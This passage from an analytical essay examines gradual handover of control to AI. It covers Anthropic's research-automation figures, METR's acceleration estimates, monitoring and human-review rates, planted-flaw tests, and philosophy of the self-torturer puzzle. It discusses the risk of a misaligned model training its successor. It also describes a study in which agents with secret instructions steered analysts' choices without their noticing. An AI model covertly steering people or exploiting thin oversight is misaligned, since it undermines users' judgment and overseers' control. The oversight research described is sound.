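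They also want organisations and governments to track the composition of decisive coalitions over time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), published two months after their report, also proposes long-term studies, but it still considers a formal definition of gradual disempowerment a task for further research, even for military systems alone. Counting coalitions suits organisations with written voting rules. It is less useful where an officer formally approves every order but rarely has time to question one. For such cases, RAND's researchers are developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making in the settings where people use it.

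## Research work at AI companies: a handover that can be measured

An audit of a handover often has plenty to measure. An organisation can count the tasks it has given to AI systems and publish the total every few months. This suggests an objection to comparing handovers with the older puzzles. The self-torturer gets into trouble because he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. If people can follow a handover this closely, they should be able to see a loss of control coming and stop in time.

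Research at AI companies is the best-recorded test case. AI systems there now do much of the work of building their successors, and the companies publish figures on this that outsiders have begun to check.

### How Anthropic grades its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help), and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic grades the research on a scale of automation levels from the research organisation Epoch AI.

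| Level | Who does the task | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with no AI or with some assistance | under 10% |
| AL3 | AI does large parts under close human direction | about 64% or more |
| AL4 | AI does most of it from a general request, and people supervise and approve | 26% |
| AL5 | AI alone | none |

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a task at AL4. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

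The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of involvement.

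So Claude models did much of the work, described how it was done and graded the description. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to judge AI work is risky and that there is no standard method. An error common to all the Claude models could make the figure too high or too low, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The sample also came from written records, so it may leave out choices that researchers settle in conversation. If the method was the same for both dates, errors like these are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, though the exact number is less certain than the direction of the change.

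### Doing the work, checking it and deciding what to do

A single percentage covers different activities. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between doing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They would call the handover complete once AI agents develop their own successors without humans directing, executing, reviewing or authorising any of the work. They say the leading companies expect this between 2027 and 2028.

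The handover has gone furthest in the execution of research. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code merged into its codebase. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had put the figure at 80 per cent in the summer. OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

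The review figures also come from the companies, but Pistillo and colleagues had to combine several of them. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 transcripts a week, or at most one in a million. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, monitors pass on between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 for review.

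These figures cover only dedicated safety review, so they don't count engineers who read an agent's code before merging it. Anthropic's figure also covers only its most-used internal platform. The Next Web reported that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's output, so people were evidently still reading a good deal of code. The percentages also don't show whether the monitors pick out the right 50 transcripts each week, since a useless filter could send people as many as a good one.

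Decision-making is the part of research that AI companies have handed over least. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into setting the direction of research and authorising consequential steps, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. People still choose the general direction and make the consequential decisions. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was choosing the direction.

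Pistillo and colleagues also cite the rise to 26 per cent as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. The figure doesn't support this, because at AL4 people still supervise and approve the results. The body of the same report also says that the major decisions remain under human control.

### How much faster the research goes

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

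METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

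The factor depends heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 | Anthropic's records |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | about 12 | Informal polls and interviews at Anthropic |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 against earlier growth | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's internal scores |
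| The same comparison with other developers' models included | 1.4 | METR |

None of these figures measures human control. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge their own gains. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

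Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

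### What six months of records make visible

The figures support the objection. If all 378 of Anthropic's finest-grained task categories count equally, a share of 26 per cent would be about 98 categories. Going from almost none to 98 between February and August means that about four categories a week moved up to AL4. An employee might easily miss any one of those changes, but anyone who compared the February and August figures would notice the total.

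The agency could track its error rate in the same way, using its records from state 0. The research handover is easier to follow than the self-torturer's dial in one respect, because it is so fast. The dial takes 19 years to reach the top, whereas most of the people who ran Anthropic's research in February were still there in August and could remember how they used to work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled within a few months, so they noticed the change, even if they were poor judges of its size.

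People have noticed the handover in AI research. This is enough to reject one version of the comparison with the self-torturer, in which a handover must go unnoticed because its steps are small.

### Reading the dial and feeling the pain

The sorites paradox arises even when the number of grains is known. Someone who knows that a pile has exactly 412 grains may still not know whether it is a heap. Likewise, an exact percentage of AI-led work doesn't remove the vagueness of "in control".

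The self-torturer also has an exact number on his dial, but no reliable measure of how much worse his pain has become. Anthropic's index is closer to the dial than to a measure of pain. It grades how much of the work AI does, while the feared harm is that people lose the ability to understand, redirect or stop that work.

Laboratories with the same share of AI-written code can differ in how much influence their researchers keep. In two hypothetical laboratories, AI writes all the code. The researchers in the first can explain what each program is for, test it, and go back to last month's version whenever they like. Those in the second no longer understand the code and accept whatever the systems propose. The first group may have more power than it ever had, because it can try ten ideas where it used to try one, while the second has lost much of its influence over its own research.

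The same problem affects attempts to track gradual disempowerment across society. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and government. A rising indicator could mean that people are losing influence, or that they are using a good tool to get more of what they want. To tell the difference, somebody has to study how people use the systems, through interviews or observation, and whether they could still do otherwise.

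AI can also change the total amount of work. Suppose a research team runs 100 experiments a month, then adds agents that run 300 more that nobody would have bothered to run otherwise. The AI share rises from 0 to 75 per cent, although people do the same work as before. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, called the AI share a relatively useless measure for this reason. That is too harsh, since the rise to 26 per cent shows that something important changed, but the measure can't show whether AI replaced people's work or added to it.

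### The same average, different arrangements

An average can also hide where the handovers are. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research with ten tasks each, and reports that AI leads 26 per cent of the 1,000 tasks. Those 260 tasks might be spread evenly, two or three to a line, so that people do most of the work on every project. Or AI might lead all ten tasks in 26 lines and none in the other 74. In those 26 lines, an AI system would propose an idea, run the experiment, judge the result and build on it, with people supervising from a distance.

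For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the level for each category of task and to flag every line of research in which AI leads throughout. If they are right about the danger, the second arrangement is much worse. They fear a cycle in which a model with the wrong goals helps train and test its successor, so that the successor has the same fault and is more capable. One line of research on training methods that AI leads throughout might be enough for this to happen, even if AI led very little elsewhere.

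The share of tasks that AI leads also depends on how a company divides its work. If it treated those 260 AI-led tasks as 130 larger ones and left the rest alone, AI would lead 130 of 870 tasks, or about 15 per cent, although the work in the laboratory had not changed. A standard list of tasks would prevent this. Epoch AI has proposed one, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation, but warns that monitoring progress towards automation requires more than such a list.

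### A line at a factor of two

Even a perfect index might not have a marked danger point. Nothing about 26 per cent makes it safe, and no particular change is known to happen at 50 per cent. The only marked point on the scale is AL5, where people are no longer involved at all. Like RAND's formal end state for the board, it may come too late to serve as a warning. METR criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking this problem, because research could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it.

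A company can set a threshold itself. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR had access to the private version, in which the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

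This reverses the difficulty with the heap, where the grains are easy to count but the boundary is unknown. Here the boundary is known to be a factor of two, but nobody knows the quantity well enough to say which side of it the company is on. The interval METR later gave for benchmark scores, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2 and is far wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

The practical remedy is to leave a margin for error. The top of METR's interval is nearly 50% above its central estimate of 1.9. If other estimates can be wrong by the same proportion, a company that wants to act before the true factor reaches two has to act when its estimate reaches about 1.4. That lower threshold depends on measurement error and would rise towards two as measurements improved. The margin doesn't explain why the line should be at two rather than 1.8 or 2.5.

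### Measuring the ability to correct mistakes

The objection becomes stronger if people measure what they are afraid of losing. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work, such as a harmful change to a program, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto its staff's X-ray screens.

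In a hypothetical test, a company plants 1,000 flaws. The monitors catch 900 and people catch 60 of the remaining 100, so 4 per cent get through. A year later, better monitors catch 950, but people catch only 5 of the remaining 50, so 4.5 per cent get through. The overall miss rate has hardly changed, but the share of the monitors' misses that people catch has fallen from 60 per cent to 10, so the company now depends almost entirely on the monitors. Pistillo and colleagues want to measure human reviewers separately for much the same reason. They report that companies have let outsiders test their monitors with planted flaws, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

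Their other measure for review is the time between an agent's action and a person's correction of the problem. This one can have a real threshold. Suppose reviewers can handle 50 serious cases a week. They keep up if 49 arrive each week, but if 51 arrive, the backlog grows by one case a week until something else changes. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, though a company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

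Here the company has a reason to stop at a particular point, because its agents shouldn't produce more serious cases than its reviewers can handle. It can find that point by counting cases. Crossing it would still do little harm at first, because after a year at 51 cases a week the backlog would be 52 cases, about one week's work. The threshold also depends partly on the company's own choices, since it could hire more reviewers or stop treating some cases as serious. Still, it is a much better guide than the percentage of code that AI writes.

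None of these measures covers everything people might lose. A company could catch every planted flaw and still let its agents choose the purpose of the whole research programme. For such decisions, Pistillo and colleagues suggest recording how much computing power agents may use at their own discretion, and which decisions the company has reserved for people.

### Early warning

Regular figures can show where a handover is heading, and they do so better when there are more of them. Anthropic has given two. If the share of AI-led work kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it kept multiplying at the rate it did between February and August, it would get there in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that falls between these dates, with Claude leading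 the company's research by mid-2027 and near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient to predict how the automation of AI research will go, and that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

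A public warning may not be enough to make a company slow down. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the industry to slow down while METR's researchers were still at work. Few people can have known more than he did about the pace of the handover, yet his company's research was still speeding up when METR published its findings in November. This is what one would expect from the example of the town with a thousand organisations, where each gains by automating even if its managers judge the harm correctly.

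The incentive to hand over decisions may even grow towards the end. Pistillo and colleagues appeal to Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose the agency's 1,000 kinds of decision have to be made one after another, and each takes officials a day but an AI system almost no time. The first handover shortens the process only from 1,000 days to 999, but the 999th shortens it from two days to one, which doubles the speed. The self-torturer gets the same $10,000 for every step, whereas a company racing its competitors would gain most from removing the last few people. According to Anthropic, Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make them five times as fast.

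### Limits that others can check

A company that fears losing the race has a better reason to stop if its rivals must stop too, which requires a limit they can all check. An agreement that AI may lead at most half of a company's research tasks would set such a limit. Nobody could show that 50 per cent is better than 48 or 53, but a breach would be easy to recognise if everyone used the same list of tasks and the same graders. Without measurement, the companies could agree only to keep people "in control", and each could keep claiming that it was doing so.

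A limit that is easy to measure might protect the wrong thing. A company could keep AI-led work at 49 per cent and still give its agents entire lines of research on training and testing new models. An agreement could instead set a maximum time for correcting a serious problem, or require people to catch a minimum share of planted flaws. Those limits are closer to what matters but harder to verify, since an inspector would have to run the tests inside each company.

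Companies now publish what they choose, each in its own way. Pistillo and colleagues want an American government body to set a common reporting standard and independent assessors to check the reports. They note that METR's assessment, the most extensive so far, was also meant to verify how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety work, but that check was dropped midway. Anthropic itself estimated that safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week in July. A rival deciding whether to hold back would have to take that figure on trust.

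## One person and an assistant: steps that are not noticed when taken

Anthropic can track the handover of its own research to AI because it keeps work records and can compare August with February. Somebody who uses an AI assistant for everyday decisions usually has no records to compare. Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant where to have dinner, which of two suppliers to choose and how to word a difficult email, and accepts every answer. On Sunday she tries to list the decisions she made that week and can't tell them from the ones she only approved. Every answer was sensible, and she read each one before agreeing to it, but she is surprised by how much she handed over.

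The shop owner's situation has several possible explanations. Perhaps she can't detect the change because each day is too much like the one before. Perhaps she could detect it but never checks. Or perhaps she knows that the assistant is deciding more and is glad of it. Only the first explanation matches the self-torturer's case, though he has comparison sessions and she doesn't.

### What people hand over to Claude

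Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what somebody really values, so the study mostly rates the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment.

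Each conversation gets a rating from none to severe for beliefs, value judgements and actions. For actions, "mild" covers a user who asks whether to send a message now, "moderate" a user who regularly hands over significant decisions, and "severe" one who hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic published the rates in a post about the study:

| Rating | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
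|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which the assistant severely distorted, or could have distorted, the user's beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one dimension, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

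A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, keeping almost 90 per cent of the relevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that called every conversation "mild" would fail only where people had chosen "severe". Severe cases are also rare, so even a low error rate could inflate their number. About 1,140 conversations were rated severe for beliefs, and if the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of them would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

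### Approval at the time and regret later

Most users in these conversations seem to know that they are handing something over. They ask "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and accept the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that the disempowerment comes from "people voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, on all three dimensions.

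Approval ratings fell below average in conversations where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to say that it "wasn't me". The higher approval was real, but people gave it to answers they had not yet acted on. The shop owner's satisfaction with her week is therefore weak evidence that she would be satisfied with the same habit after five years.

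People who had adopted false beliefs went on rating their conversations highly. Some believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret. The change was large enough that a friend could have seen it at once, but these users couldn't see it because they were already relying on the new belief when they judged it. The self-torturer, by contrast, has a working sense of pain, but each step is too small for him to feel.

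Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences, so the answers people approve of can influence later assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, on 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much. On this evidence, ordinary training neither pushes people to hand over more decisions nor holds them back.

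### Single conversations and long series

The study examines each conversation by itself, while a gradual handover would run through hundreds of them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that repeated instances compound, so that people may gradually end up in circumstances that don't fit their values, but their data can't test this. A severe rating for actions also requires many decisions in different areas of life, which one conversation will rarely contain, so the rate of 1 in 6,000 conversations could understate how many people delegate that much.

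Something like a series does appear within conversations. Where Claude confirmed doubtful beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Where users asked for moral verdicts or instructions, the distortion usually stayed at the same level, because they came back with the next decision, not a bigger one. This is closer to getting used to a constant level of distortion than to gradual escalation.

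The researchers measured the trend over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took months, so a new model can't be the whole explanation. People also brought more personal topics to Claude, but the rate rose within those topics too. The researchers can't rule out that different people had started leaving ratings, or that users had become more willing to describe their troubles. The trend is probably real for rated conversations, but its cause is unknown.

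### A recommendation settled by a coin toss

These conversations do not record what the user would have done without Claude. A trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, comes closer to showing this. In 86 per cent of cases, people chose the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour.

According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers recruited 61 analysts experienced in working out causes from data. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and eleven chose to work without an agent. All of them had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. Along the way they made four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. One, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев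 принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

A coin toss determined which option each agent would argue for. The agents couldn't distort the data and had to give way if the evidence went against them. Without any influence, analysts would have ended up on the agent's side about half the time. A figure of 86 per cent would result if the agent settled 72 per cent of the decisions and the analysts settled the other 28 per cent themselves, siding with the agent in half of those.

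The relevant comparison is therefore between agents arguing for opposite options, rather than between analysts with and without AI. The eleven analysts who worked alone took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the fifty who used an agent, and six of the eleven made serious mistakes, compared with three of the fifty. But those who worked alone had less experience on average, so these differences may have little to do with the agent.

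Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. They switched 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. If the agent was equally likely to take either side, 77 per cent of these decisions matched the side it argued for. The overall figure was 86 per cent, so analysts who had not stated a preference must have followed the agent more often than that.

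Afterwards 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, and 15 per cent named it as the source. In the final questionnaire, 52 per cent thought the recommendation reflected mainly their own judgement. That belief did not show whose preference had won. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the ones who thought it had taken the lead.

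### Is following a good argument a loss?

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a persuasive and sound argument doesn't mean giving up any intellectual independence. The objection holds for any one analyst. Both options were defensible, so no analyst made a mistake by following the agent, and a human colleague might have been as persuasive.

The objection is weaker for a whole profession. If a thousand analysts each lean towards a different colleague's taste, their leanings roughly cancel out, but if they use the same model, they may all lean the same way, for no reason that any of them chose. Herdağdelen and his co-authors fear this for policy and research. However, they deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered only one task. The effect could be much smaller in ordinary work.

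The gap was already smaller for the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent didn't. This difference could be due to chance. TecnoAndroid reports one-sided p-values of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants. By that stage the analysts had numerical results, and the cooperative had set a minimum productivity gain of 3 to 4 per cent. Fixing that standard beforehand left the agent less room to influence the recommendation, although its earlier advice may already have affected the results.

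### Differences nobody can see from inside

An analyst in the trial could read the agent's recommendation and its reasons, but she had no way to know, however closely she examined her own work, that she would probably have made the opposite choice if the toss had gone the other way. The trial therefore supports the claim that people can't detect some of the influence on them.

Even so, she isn't quite in the self-torturer's position, because the agent's influence was large and fifty people were enough to reveal it. She just couldn't see how she would have responded if her agent had argued the other way.

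An Anthropic experiment with AI agents that made deals for people also suggests that people may not notice when they lose out. Participants with the weaker model, Haiku, got clearly worse prices than those with Opus. But they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for Opus users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Using both models didn't make the difference much easier to notice. Of 28 people who had used each model in different rounds, 17 preferred the Opus round and 11 the Haiku round. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six.

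People also failed to notice this sort of influence before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The false prices swayed both groups equally, although the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted being influenced, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

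### Checking in the wrong place

In other cases people could have obtained the evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. "Doesn't look" is a little unfair to them, since they did look, but took finding nothing to mean that nothing was wrong.

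TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Monetary rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly, so laziness probably isn't the main cause. People don't check an answer more carefully if it doesn't seem doubtful to them.

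The evidence for approval is strongest in personal conversations, while the evidence for poor checking is strongest where people supervise an agent's work. There is good evidence that people can be influenced in a single judgement without being able to detect it. No study here follows the same people through a long series of small handovers, so there is no direct evidence yet of a gradual change that nobody could notice.

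### Records, comparisons and practice

Records are the obvious remedy for people who could notice the steps but don't look in the right place. An analyst who writes down her choice and her reasons before she opens the agent can later count how often she changed her mind after using it. The record must contain something that could prove her wrong. A list of tests passed would have reassured the 36 supervisors, because they had already run the tests.

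Pistillo and colleagues would extend their test with planted flaws to the proposals that AI agents submit for important decisions. This would catch careless approval, but it wouldn't detect what was found in the trial behind the 86 per cent figure, which they use to motivate the extension. The analysts in that trial chose between two sound options, and a person could reject every flawed proposal and still let the agent settle every choice between good ones. Detecting that would require varying which option the agent favours.

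When a person can't detect an assistant's influence at all, paying closer attention won't help, but comparing her decisions with ones made without it, or long before, can. The Transmitter cites a test of this kind, in which 50 professional mammogram readers interpreted cases with and without computer aid. The six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid. An organisation can repeat such a test every year and compare the results with those of its first. A single user could do a cruder version by asking for the strongest case for the option the assistant rejected, or by comparing this year's decisions with ones she made before she had an assistant, if she kept a record of them.

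Neither remedy does much for someone who notices and approves, because she already knows what a record would tell her. She may also be right to approve. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. They would count the loss of a skill she needs to see her situation accurately or judge what matters to her. Those are the skills worth practising without AI, so that she can still change her mind about delegating. The shop owner might write her own first drafts of three difficult emails a week, which would take an hour at twenty minutes each. Nobody has measured whether that is enough.

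## Where the self-torturer should stop: plans, vague projects and arbitrary points

The shop owner who writes three difficult emails a week without her assistant could as easily have chosen two or four. Anyone who stops partway through a series of small steps has the same difficulty in choosing where to stop. Philosophers have mostly discussed it through the self-torturer, who earns $10,000 each time he turns his dial up one setting. Quinn supposed that he reasonably prefers every setting to the one before it, so no single turn is obviously a mistake.

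Nearly everyone thinks the self-torturer should turn the dial at least a few times and stop before the pain ruins his life. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh disagrees. According to Andreou's *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015), MacIntosh argues that a man with these preferences should go all the way to 1,000, since at each setting he would be worse off staying than moving to the next. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man also has views about the series as a whole, because he would never choose the last of the 1,001 settings if he could pick any of them in a single decision.

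### Choosing a setting in advance

Quinn's advice to the self-torturer was to pick a reasonable setting before starting, say 300, and to stop there even though 301 will look better when he reaches 300. White explains that, for Quinn, a reasonable plan still binds someone if it correctly anticipated everything, including his later preferences. The self-torturer knew from the start that he would want to go on at 300, so that desire is not new information, and only new information would justify a new plan.

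Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25, goes on to 26 and stays there. She has more money than she planned and can't feel any difference. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that someone who abandons her plan should expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it, because the plan was her best chance of stopping. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before an outcome she knows is unbearable, with or without a plan. Bratman's prediction is surely right about some people, but that doesn't show that every rational person must keep to her plan.

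White has a more basic objection. Suppose the man makes no plan, trusts himself to stop in time, and ends up at 1,000 in agony. He has gone badly wrong, but he hasn't broken a plan. His mistake wasn't failing to make one either, because another man could also set off without a plan, stop comfortably at 300, and avoid the mistake. Planning may be a good way to avoid the mistake, but it doesn't explain what the mistake is.

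### One requirement and many permissions

Tenenbaum and Raffman start from ordinary projects such as writing a book. One Sunday afternoon the writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work. No single extra article would have prevented the book, but someone who always read one more would never finish it. They call this a vague project, because the writer doesn't achieve or ruin it at any definite moment. Someone buying milk on the way home past seven shops can skip any one of them, but has to stop at the seventh after passing the first six, whereas no article is the writer's last chance to go back to work.

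On their account, a vague project creates one requirement and many permissions. The writer must do enough work over the whole period, and at any moment she may work even if she would rather read. The self-torturer has two vague projects: living relatively free of pain and having enough money. He may refuse an offer for the sake of the first, as long as he doesn't refuse so early that the second fails. If he goes all the way to setting 1,000, his whole course of action is irrational even though no single turn of the dial was.

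White thinks these permissions are too generous as they stand. If a nuclear plant near your office is leaking radiation, staying to work on an article would probably shorten your life considerably, and leaving wouldn't harm the article at all. Staying isn't reasonable just because the work belongs to a vague project. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the permissions have exceptions. The obvious way to state this exception is that you should take an option that substantially helps one project when the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any. White points out that the self-torturer would then have to take the money every week.

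Elson doubts that the self-torturer needs permissions at all. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the puzzle is a sorites, because the man is asking whether a little more pain is worth $10,000, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that this wouldn't help with most vague projects, since a writer does have to decide when a manuscript has become a good enough book. He thinks it also fails for the self-torturer, whose turns run from those clearly worth taking to those clearly not worth taking. The claim that the man should always take the next turn is then another tolerance principle, and false like the others. If so, standard decision theory never required him to go to 1,000. He should stop somewhere in the zone where it is vague whether another turn is worth it. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, which summarizes part of his later book, Tenenbaum still denies that there must be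 a last moment at which someone can stop listening to the radio without spoiling her baking.

Elson's argument depends on the turns becoming less worthwhile as the self-torturer goes on. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker who gets the same pleasure from every cigarette and runs the same small, independent risk of cancer each time. Standard theory then allows her to smoke always or never, but not to smoke a few and quit, which many people would think the sensible course.

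A handover could have this structure too. If each of the agency's 1,000 handovers carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of losing control permanently, the total risk is about 10 per cent after 105 handovers and about 63 per cent after all of them. An official might accept a 10 per cent risk but reject a 63 per cent one. Yet the 106th handover carries the same risk as the first, and if control has survived so far, the earlier risks are over. A standard theorist would call her confused, while Tenenbaum and Raffman could let her care about the whole series. Neither answer seems fully satisfying. Elson also concedes that if a step makes no difference to how the self-torturer feels, it is hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000.

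### Preferences and verdicts

Andreou thinks people misdescribe the puzzle when they say that rational choices lead the man to an option he likes less than his starting point. Because his preferences run in a circle, he likes every setting less than some other, so that can't be what is wrong with setting 1,000 in particular.

Andreou distinguishes preferences, which compare options, from appraisals, which place an option in a category such as good or terrible. The two do not always match. Raffman had suggested that people may put two similar patches of colour in different categories when they judge each one alone, but in the same category when they judge them together. Similarly, the man may find the pain no worse at one setting than at the one before, although he would call his life good at some settings and terrible at others far along the dial. Andreou thinks he should stop following his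 preferences between neighbouring settings when they would take him into a needlessly low category. He will then settle for a setting he likes less than the next one, but that is true wherever he stops below 1,000.

This makes sense of restraint without requiring a plan or a numerical value for each setting. But "terrible" is as vague as "heap", so the man can still ask which turn would make his life terrible. He also can't use the categories to decide where to stop among the good settings.

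### Answering for the whole course

White thinks the self-torturer may take the next step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made one. This explains what a self-torturer who never planned did wrong. White tentatively adopts Erik Carlson's test of a reasonable plan, which is to stop at the highest setting that the self-torturer prefers to every lower one.

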